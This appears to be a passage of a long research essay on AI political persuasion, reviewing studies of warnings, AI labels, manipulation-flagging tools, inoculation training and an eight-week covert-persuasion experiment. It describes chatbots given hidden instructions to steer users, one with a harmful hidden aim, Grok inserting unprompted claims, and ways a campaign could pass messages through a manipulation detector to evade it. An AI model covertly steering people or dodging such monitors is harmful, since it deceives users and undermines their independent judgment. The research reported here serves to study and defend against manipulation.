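Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 among those who saw the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the longer one. The shorter warning therefore made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive and the longer one 28%, though the true reduction for the longer warning is probably between 16% and 40%. With the blank screen, 34% of people abandoned their view altogether, compared with 22% with the longer warning. The general notice about bias made no detectable difference.

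People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, and they were not clearly more dismissive, though people who distrust a source might be expected to say little and ignore it. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning stirred party loyalty, so people defended their side against an opponent. But a careful person would also argue with a source she had reason to doubt, and we can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right. Either way, ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' position, so the warning left more people holding views that economists consider mistaken.

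### A short warning about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that mentioned no party. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 then argued with people about housing, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 subjects, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total.

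Orchinik and Rand's main estimate is that the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. But the size of the effect depends on how it is averaged. Without a warning, opinions moved by 8.4 points out of 100, and the warning reduced this by 2.1 points, or a quarter. To get 48%, they calculated the percentage reduction for each subject and then combined the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. That figure probably reflects mostly the housing experiment, because the other experiment had fewer than 30 people for each combination of subject and warning.

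Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. That is surprising because DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning worked only when it named a side. The difference may be due to wording, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that somebody might have set the chatbot up to persuade them. Small changes in wording can matter even for warnings about honest mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people in a medical task the AI's error rate, stated either as how often it was wrong or as how often it was right. Those who read how often it was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions.

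Orchinik and Rand's warning hardly affected trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a difference that could be chance. They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted at persuasion. But they did not test whether it reduced belief in accurate claims from AI, which could happen even if people trusted AI as much as before.

### Why a label of origin does less than a warning about motive

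Lawmakers have mostly favoured simpler labels that identify content as AI-generated. The EU's AI Act requires such labels, and two failed bills in the US Congress would have imposed similar requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness*.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the message's effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about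 2 points either way. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference.

Labels don't seem to make conversations with AI less persuasive either. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, a prominent AI label did not reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness. In a 2025 study cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that a model could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they thought it was human.

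People can rate an argument lower because it is labelled as coming from AI and still change their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another experiment in the survey, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice.

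Labels that disclose AI origin have more effect on pictures than on written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label that called the image manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that gave the image's origin and warned that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The merits of an argument about student athletes don't depend on who wrote it, but a photograph persuades people because it seems to record something that happened, and learning that a computer made it removes that evidence.

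Knowing the motive behind an argument should change how people treat it. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter four reasons to support a new reservoir and none to oppose it. If she thinks the chatbot is neutral, she will conclude that there is little to say against the reservoir, because a neutral guide would have mentioned any serious objection. If she knows that the company that would build it wrote the chatbot's instructions, she can't conclude anything from the lack of objections. The four reasons are as strong as before, but she no longer assumes they cover everything that matters. Learning only that a machine wrote them would not help her, since a machine can be neutral or partisan. This would explain why warnings about motive weaken persuasion without eliminating it. It doesn't explain why the "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment, which also disclosed a motive, made no clear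 difference.

Warnings about bias have also failed when the AI helped people write. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Participants' own opinions moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias before or afterwards did not reduce the shift, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Most of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", The Transmitter reports. Suspicious participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study disputed a chatbot's claims, but people may be less likely to argue with an autocomplete suggestion because it becomes part of their own essay.

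### Tools that flag manipulation during a chat

In 2026, researchers built two tools that try to show people which messages to doubt, something a warning at the start of a conversation doesn't do.

The first, AI Watchdog, puts an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate language model checks each exchange for five tactics, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human memories. When it detects one, the dog barks and the user sees the name of the suspected tactic and a question that prompts them to reconsider. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested the dog on the 150 Americans who planned a trip and a presentation with a manipulative chatbot. The participants were in five groups of 30, two of which were briefed on the tactics beforehand instead of getting live alerts. The figures in the table are percentages.

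| Help that people received | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Briefing, then writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3 | 10.7 |
| Live alerts they could dismiss | 53.7 | 4.3 |
| Live alerts that required a written reply | 63.0 | 0.7 |

Only the dismissible alerts made a clear difference, lowering the share of steered choices by 18 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 28. In one of those choices, the chatbot promoted the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who had the dismissible alerts.

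These people flagged hardly any more messages than the group without help, and they reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. They may have seen no point in flagging a message the dog had already barked at, but that wouldn't explain their answers about awareness. They seem more likely to have discounted the influence without becoming more conscious of it. The dog may simply have made them warier of every suggestion, especially since nearly a third of its alerts were for messages in which the researchers had planned no manipulation.

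The second tool, DISARM, gives users more detail. Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they chose. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on its manipulative replies. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and revealed the hidden aim.

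People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a scale from 0 to 100 without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions when they used the tool, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 without it. Their willingness to act on the chatbot's advice fell too, but by less.

Few people used the information to confront the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said and fewer than 5% challenged its motives, while 40% showed no resistance at all. That last figure probably overstates how passive people were, because it covers whole conversations of about eight messages, and the notice appeared only after the third reply.

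DISARM also had an advantage that no ordinary user would have, because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply and the tool could read that choice. When Smith and colleagues asked another model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other. AI Watchdog works from the text, but it looks for five fairly conspicuous tactics, while DISARM covers seventeen. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what accurate flags could achieve if someone could produce them. The experiment also does not show how much of the effect came from the flags, since the opening notice alone might have produced a good part of it.

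### Training people in advance

Training could protect people wherever they meet a persuader, without a tool running beside the chat. The best-known form is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He and his colleagues tested this on beliefs that almost everyone held but had never had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People who had first read a weak attack on the belief, together with a rebuttal, resisted a stronger attack better than those who had read only arguments in its favour.

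Later researchers taught people to recognise techniques rather than particular arguments. After playing *Bad News*, an online game in which players produce misinformation themselves, people rated tweets that used common misinformation techniques as less reliable, according to a review by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains put the average effect of inoculation and advance warnings at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations.

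A later meta-analysis in the same review, of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrustful in general, which sceptics worry it does. The results for emotional manipulation are less encouraging. Across five studies with 7,286 people, inoculation helped them identify emotionally manipulative content, but it helped them tell truth from falsehood only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense because accurate content, such as a warning about a real danger, can also be frightening.

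The effects also fade. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments with 11,759 people. They found that inoculation through text or video could still work after a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders made the protection last longer.

Most of this research used posts, headlines and videos, so it may not apply to conversations. The briefings in the AI Watchdog experiment were a small test of inoculation against a chatbot, and their effect could be due to chance. Training people to spot emotional language would give them no reason to be suspicious of 37 calm factual claims.

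Another approach is to teach people how language models work. For *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game in which players take the part of a model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and learn to pick the replies that earn the highest reward. The 274 American participants either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, hand over money for no good reason or book a particular hotel.

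Playing the game lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. A chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half of the players would persuade about 37% of them. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

### The cost of indiscriminate distrust

A defence that weakens all persuasion can leave people worse informed. Suppose that accurate chatbots move people 10 points towards the truth and misleading ones move them 10 points away from it, and that nine conversations in ten are with accurate ones. The average movement towards the truth is then:

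(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8 points

A warning that halves the effect of every chatbot cuts this to 4 points. If most of the chatbots were misleading, the same warning would help. A warning that mainly weakened the misleading ones would be better in both cases, but few experiments have tested whether warnings do this.

Studies give mixed results on whether warnings and training help people tell sound appeals from manipulative ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made people more resistant to an argument that most economists accept. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, players of LLMimic were less likely to give to Save the Children and to pay a swindler, though each difference was too small to be reliable on its own. Among people who did pay, players gave the charity an average of $72, against $63 for those who had watched a video instead, and gave the swindler $43, against $61. This hints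 that players distinguished somewhat between the two, but the groups were small and included only people the chatbot had already persuaded.

Labels that disclose the use of AI can make it harder for people to tell true information from false. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which an AI label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, because people assumed that AI had made up the whole story. The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI's involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

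Discounting what a chatbot says probably does the least harm on the topics that Orchinik and Rand chose, such as the death penalty. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of that issue, so a voter who discounts a one-sided case against the death penalty hasn't necessarily rejected anything true. Discounting does more harm when the chatbot is correcting a false rumour about where to vote.

### Whether persuaders can adapt

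The results for short warnings are good evidence against the strongest form of the fifth premise. A one-paragraph warning reduced political persuasion by between a quarter and a half, even though participants did not have to detect a tactic or work out which side the chatbot was on. Politicians also warn voters about AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Trump has often called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have criticised it for reproducing human prejudices. Most people in their comparison group did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. If voters come to see chatbots as partisan, experiments with chatbots that seem neutral will overstate how persuasive chatbots are.

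A campaign that builds a chatbot to win votes has no reason to begin with a paragraph warning voters about manipulation. The warning would have to be required by law, or come from the company that runs the chatbot or from something voters had read earlier. In the experiments, people read the warning just before the conversation and gave their final opinions just after. Voters who saw the same warning every day might stop reading it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people do this with computer security warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this down.

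Persuaders can also prepare for a defence. The model behind AI Watchdog is free to download, so a campaign could run its chatbot's messages through it and send only those that trigger no alert. A developer could train a reward model on conversations with people who had read Orchinik and Rand's warning, to learn what still persuades them. These methods might make the campaign less persuasive, as avoiding suspicion did for the shopping chatbots. But none of these experiments tested a defence against a persuader that had prepared for it, so the reductions of 28%, 48% and 78% may be higher than a defence would achieve after the first few months.

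A campaign could use warnings to discredit a reliable chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison made the same chatbot look hostile to Republicans and to Democrats by selecting true facts about one man. If a reliable chatbot kept correcting a candidate's false claims, he could use the same method to make it look hostile to his party, and many of his supporters would then argue with the corrections.

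## How much AI persuasion reaches voters in ordinary life

The sixth premise of the argument about elections is that enough voters encounter this kind of persuasion to change a result. Most chatbot experiments can't test this premise because the researchers paid people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Outside these studies, a voter may never use a chatbot, or may use one only for tasks unrelated to politics, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

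### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), separated two steps in a change of opinion. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. Put roughly:

share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

A message that persuades 20% of the people who hear it will persuade 10% of voters if half of them hear it, but only 0.2% if 1% do.

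Zaller also argued that the people who receive the most political messages are harder to persuade. They follow politics closely, so they know enough to recognise and reject messages that conflict with their own side. People who ignore politics would be easier to persuade, but few messages reach them. A chatbot that discusses politics only when its users bring it up has the same difficulty, because those users probably have the firmest views.

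Most experiments show the message to every participant, so they don't test whether it would reach people on its own. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland gave this as one reason why experiments found much larger changes of opinion than surveys of people in ordinary life.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment that left the first step largely to chance. They published it that November in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

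The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, much like ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and about 4,400 people signed up. Those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks on the service, such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups.

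- **Covert:** 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- **Control:** 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- **Overt:** 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view of basic income.

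The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. A second model checked these remarks and deleted a closing paragraph if the mention of basic income seemed forced. For eight weeks, every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

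The table shows how far opinions moved toward the position the chatbot argued for, with plausible ranges in brackets. For the last row, the researchers imagined a ballot measure to pay every adult $1,500 a month. They counted supporters as voting yes and everyone else as voting no.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
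| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in the imagined vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in one direction. Short surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week and showed no sign of one building up. A shift of 0.05 on a five-point scale is about what Coppock and colleagues found for a single television ad.

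Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily news story about the economy and suggested conversation topics, which nearly doubled the share over the remaining three weeks. Still, 40% of the covert group finished the experiment without seeing a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

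AI would have had fewer chances to persuade people on political subjects other than the economy. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations and economic problems another 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Only 0.7% were about the midterm elections, although the experiment ran until five weeks before polling day.

### Why rarity explains only part of the result

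The average effect of 0.034 includes people who never received the message. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided this average by the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey. This is lower than the share who saw any mention of basic income, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned it without taking its assigned side.

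0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The calculation assumes that the instruction could change people's opinions only through such conversations. Its result is still less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

The covert message's smaller reach explains only part of the gap. If it had been as persuasive as the overt message but had reached half as many people, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that. The covert approach was therefore about ten times weaker overall, by a factor of two because it reached fewer people and a factor of five because it was less persuasive to those it reached.

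One likely reason is that the covert message was shorter. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt conversation. Another likely reason is that the effect faded, since many people had read those words weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.14 standard deviations after the same adjustment, about two-fifths of the overt effect. This is only a rough indication, because people who were discussing the economy that day may differ from the rest.

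More frequent mentions might also have helped. Velez and colleagues compared people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings to bring up basic income with people whose conversations suggested few. The top third were no more persuaded than the bottom third, although they went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78. The researchers take this as further evidence that the message was weak. But at the average effect per conversation, one extra conversation would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

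Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers had paid their participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The hidden instruction shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine. People may be easier or harder to persuade about social media than about basic income, but a chatbot can evidently persuade without declaring its aim if people have some reason to discuss the subject with it at length.

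### Suspicion and the limits of the experiment

Even these passing remarks made some people suspicious. The covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the service was biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also less willing to keep using it, by 0.14 points, and less willing to recommend it to a friend. They did not trust it any less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else, though they were earning money for their conversations.

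Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The risk from such restrained remarks looks small, and a company that badly wanted a particular result might accept it. The risk would be larger if the chatbot pushed harder. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where they were easy to notice.

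In some ways, the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it normally is. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers also paid people to keep talking and steered them towards economics. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

In other ways, the experiment probably understates how much a determined company could sway voters. The researchers changed only the system prompt and used no post-training to make the models more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only about a month, and they had read before signing up that they might see persuasive information. They were also unusually interested in politics. About 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states, and Zaller's account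 suggests that such people are harder to persuade.

The experiment is therefore a good guide to what a cautious company could achieve by adding a paragraph to its chatbot's instructions, but not to what a company less worried about getting caught could achieve by retraining its model for the same purpose.

### From a change of opinion to a change in votes

Zaller's two steps can give a rough estimate of AI persuasion's effect on an election. Suppose 1% of voters have an overt conversation with a chatbot about a ballot measure, and 21 in every 100 of them move to the chatbot's side. Support for the measure then shifts by 0.01 × 21, or 0.21 percentage points.

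Suppose that half of all voters use an assistant whose maker has secretly told it to favour the measure. The covert effect in the experiment was 1 point, which already accounts for people who never saw the message, so support would shift by 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 points. The third calculation in the table is for a presidential race, where experiments before the 2024 election suggest that an overt conversation moves at most about 1.5 votes in 100.

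| Kind of persuasion | Voters reached or using the chatbot | Average effect, in percentage points | Shift in support, in percentage points | Votes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, on a ballot measure | 1% | 21 | 0.21 | 2,100 |
| Overt, in a presidential race | 1% | 1.5 | 0.015 | 150 |
| Covert, on a ballot measure | 50% | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.9) | 5,000 |

Covert persuasion wins more votes in this example because it reaches fifty times as many people. But the estimated range for its effect includes zero, so it might win none, whereas overt conversations clearly sway people who take part in them.

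All of these figures rest on generous assumptions.

- The effect lasts until people vote. In Britain, about 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month, which would cut 0.21 points to less than 0.1.
- Everyone the chatbot talks to has room to move. The experiment's chatbots argued against each person's own view, but a campaign's chatbot would also spend time on people who already agree with it.
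- Views on a little-discussed policy are as good a guide as votes. The presidential figures show how much this matters, since the same 1% of voters yields fourteen times fewer votes.
- The other side does nothing. Two rival chatbots would partly cancel each other out.
- The people who change their minds are as likely to vote as anyone else.

It helps the persuader that a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, because the first candidate loses a vote and the second gains one.

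### Voters who asked chatbots for advice in 2026

AI persuasion can reach voters when they ask a chatbot about an election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who was undecided in the city's mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the city council.

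Requests for voting advice seem to have been rare before the last weeks of the campaign. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude, the company's consumer chatbot, in one week of late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations. That figure may be high, since EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes it as the upper end of the plausible range. About 0.002% of conversations broke Anthropic's rules on election misuse.

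*Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May, found that only about half a percent of conversations were mainly about politics. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The share about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

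The general election brought a much larger increase. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the level in late September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but requests for help deciding how to vote were much more common in judicial races and ballot measures.

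The share of users who discuss the election with Claude can be much larger than the share of conversations about it. If someone has fifty conversations over a few weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be. For requests for voting advice, at 0.01% per conversation, the chance of at least one is 0.5%. A few keen users probably account for many of the political conversations, so the true shares of users would be lower than these figures.

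These figures also describe only Claude, whose users may differ from other chatbot users. A Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that 42% of those users search for information with them. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

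### Political lean without any instruction

A chatbot's answers can favour one side without anyone instructing it to. The slant may come from its training text, or from post-training, because the people who rated its answers preferred those they agreed with. In the British experiment on spoken conversations, for example, GPT-4o shifted people's views of feminism even when it was given no position to defend.

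A chatbot's accidental political lean could affect more people than a secret instruction to mention one policy. It can shape the answer to any political question a user asks, without the awkward change of subject that made people suspicious in the eight-week experiment. It may also push all of the chatbot's users in the same direction. Their votes might still shift, but on Susser and colleagues' account nobody has manipulated them, because nobody intended to influence them.

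Developers try to train such leans away. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards Claude for balanced answers during training and also asks for neutrality in its system prompt. On the company's own test, which checks whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and care, two of its models scored 95% and 96%. The test doesn't measure how the answers affect readers. A high average also doesn't guarantee a balanced reply when a voter asks about two candidates for a county court and one has a detailed website while the other has none.

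It is still unclear how much a lean of this kind affects actual votes. An experiment could compare voters who asked an ordinary chatbot about an election with voters who asked one adjusted to be more neutral, but researchers would have to reach them while they were still deciding how to vote.

### AI campaign texts and AI-made ads

Campaigns can't wait for voters to ask questions, so some now start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots in the midterms to exchange text messages with voters. The campaign supplies approved material and tells the chatbot how to engage people. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used one while running as a Democrat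 in heavily Republican West Virginia.

Texting is the closest everyday equivalent to the persuasive conversations in the experiments, but only if voters text back. If a campaign held 3,000 conversations a day for 30 days, each with a different voter, it would hold 90,000 in total. At the 1.5 votes gained per hundred conversations in the 2024 presidential experiment, that would yield 1,350 votes, which is a lot in a close race for the House of Representatives. But participants in that experiment had agreed to take part and exchanged several messages, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected text may reply with one question or a demand to be left alone. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting business said AI would revolutionise campaigning, while others called political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

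Campaigns can also use AI to make ads, which avoid this problem because they require no effort from viewers. But an ad can't answer a viewer's objections or make 37 claims in 15 minutes, so there is little reason to expect an AI-made ad to work better than an ordinary one. AI mostly helps by making it cheap to produce and test many versions.

AI-made ads can also mislead voters by making a candidate appear to say things he never said. A viewer who believes the speech is real has received false evidence about him, even if the ad has little effect on her vote.

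### Whether exposure is the bottleneck

Velez and colleagues argue that chatbots are highly persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. To have a large effect, a company would need its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either would make the company easier to catch. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, is even less worried about AI deciding elections, and thinks a steady loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger.

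Election-related use of AI is fairly clearly growing. According to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of the company's products that year, and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5% on Election Day in 2026, because they include business products as well as the consumer chatbot and cover weeks rather than a single day. This growth mostly means more people looking up information, which becomes a problem only if the answers are slanted or wrong. But it also removes part of the obstacle that the eight-week experiment ran into, because a voter who asks about the election gives the AI a chance to persuade her.

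Persuaders may also get better at finding an audience. Before releasing two models in 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though they would still have needed substantial human direction. Someone running a freely downloadable model of similar ability would face no such safeguards. But fake accounts also have to get people's attention, so Zaller's first step would still limit them.

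Another reply is that very few votes can decide a close race. Friedman (2026) reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that on the morning after the midterms, with the count unfinished, a few dozen votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race. The 150 votes per million in the presidential example could tip a race like that, but so could a batch of letters or a rainy afternoon, and nobody can tell beforehand which race will be that close. A campaign with limited money would have to spread its effort over many races that turned out not to need it. A company that controls a popular assistant could cover every race with one instruction, so the reply applies more to companies than to campaigns.

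Covert influence is also hard to observe, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that it isn't happening. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and still could not distinguish an effect of 1 percentage point on the imagined vote from zero. A similar experiment would need roughly 37,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size, and a real election has no control group. Audits of a chatbot's answers avoid this problem, and should work well for detecting a lean or an instruction that applies to everyone. They would work less well if the chatbot slanted its answers only for undecided voters in three states, because the auditors would have to pass for those voters.

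The evidence supports the view that low exposure limits AI persuasion in prominent races, where voters have already heard most of the arguments and the people who discuss politics with a chatbot tend to have made up their minds. The evidence for this view is weaker in races at the bottom of the ballot. Even someone who follows politics closely may have no opinion in a contest between two unknown judges, and people most often asked Claude to help them decide in contests like these. If 5% of voters in such a race consulted a chatbot and its answer moved 10% of them, support would shift by half a percentage point, even if no one steered the conversation towards politics.
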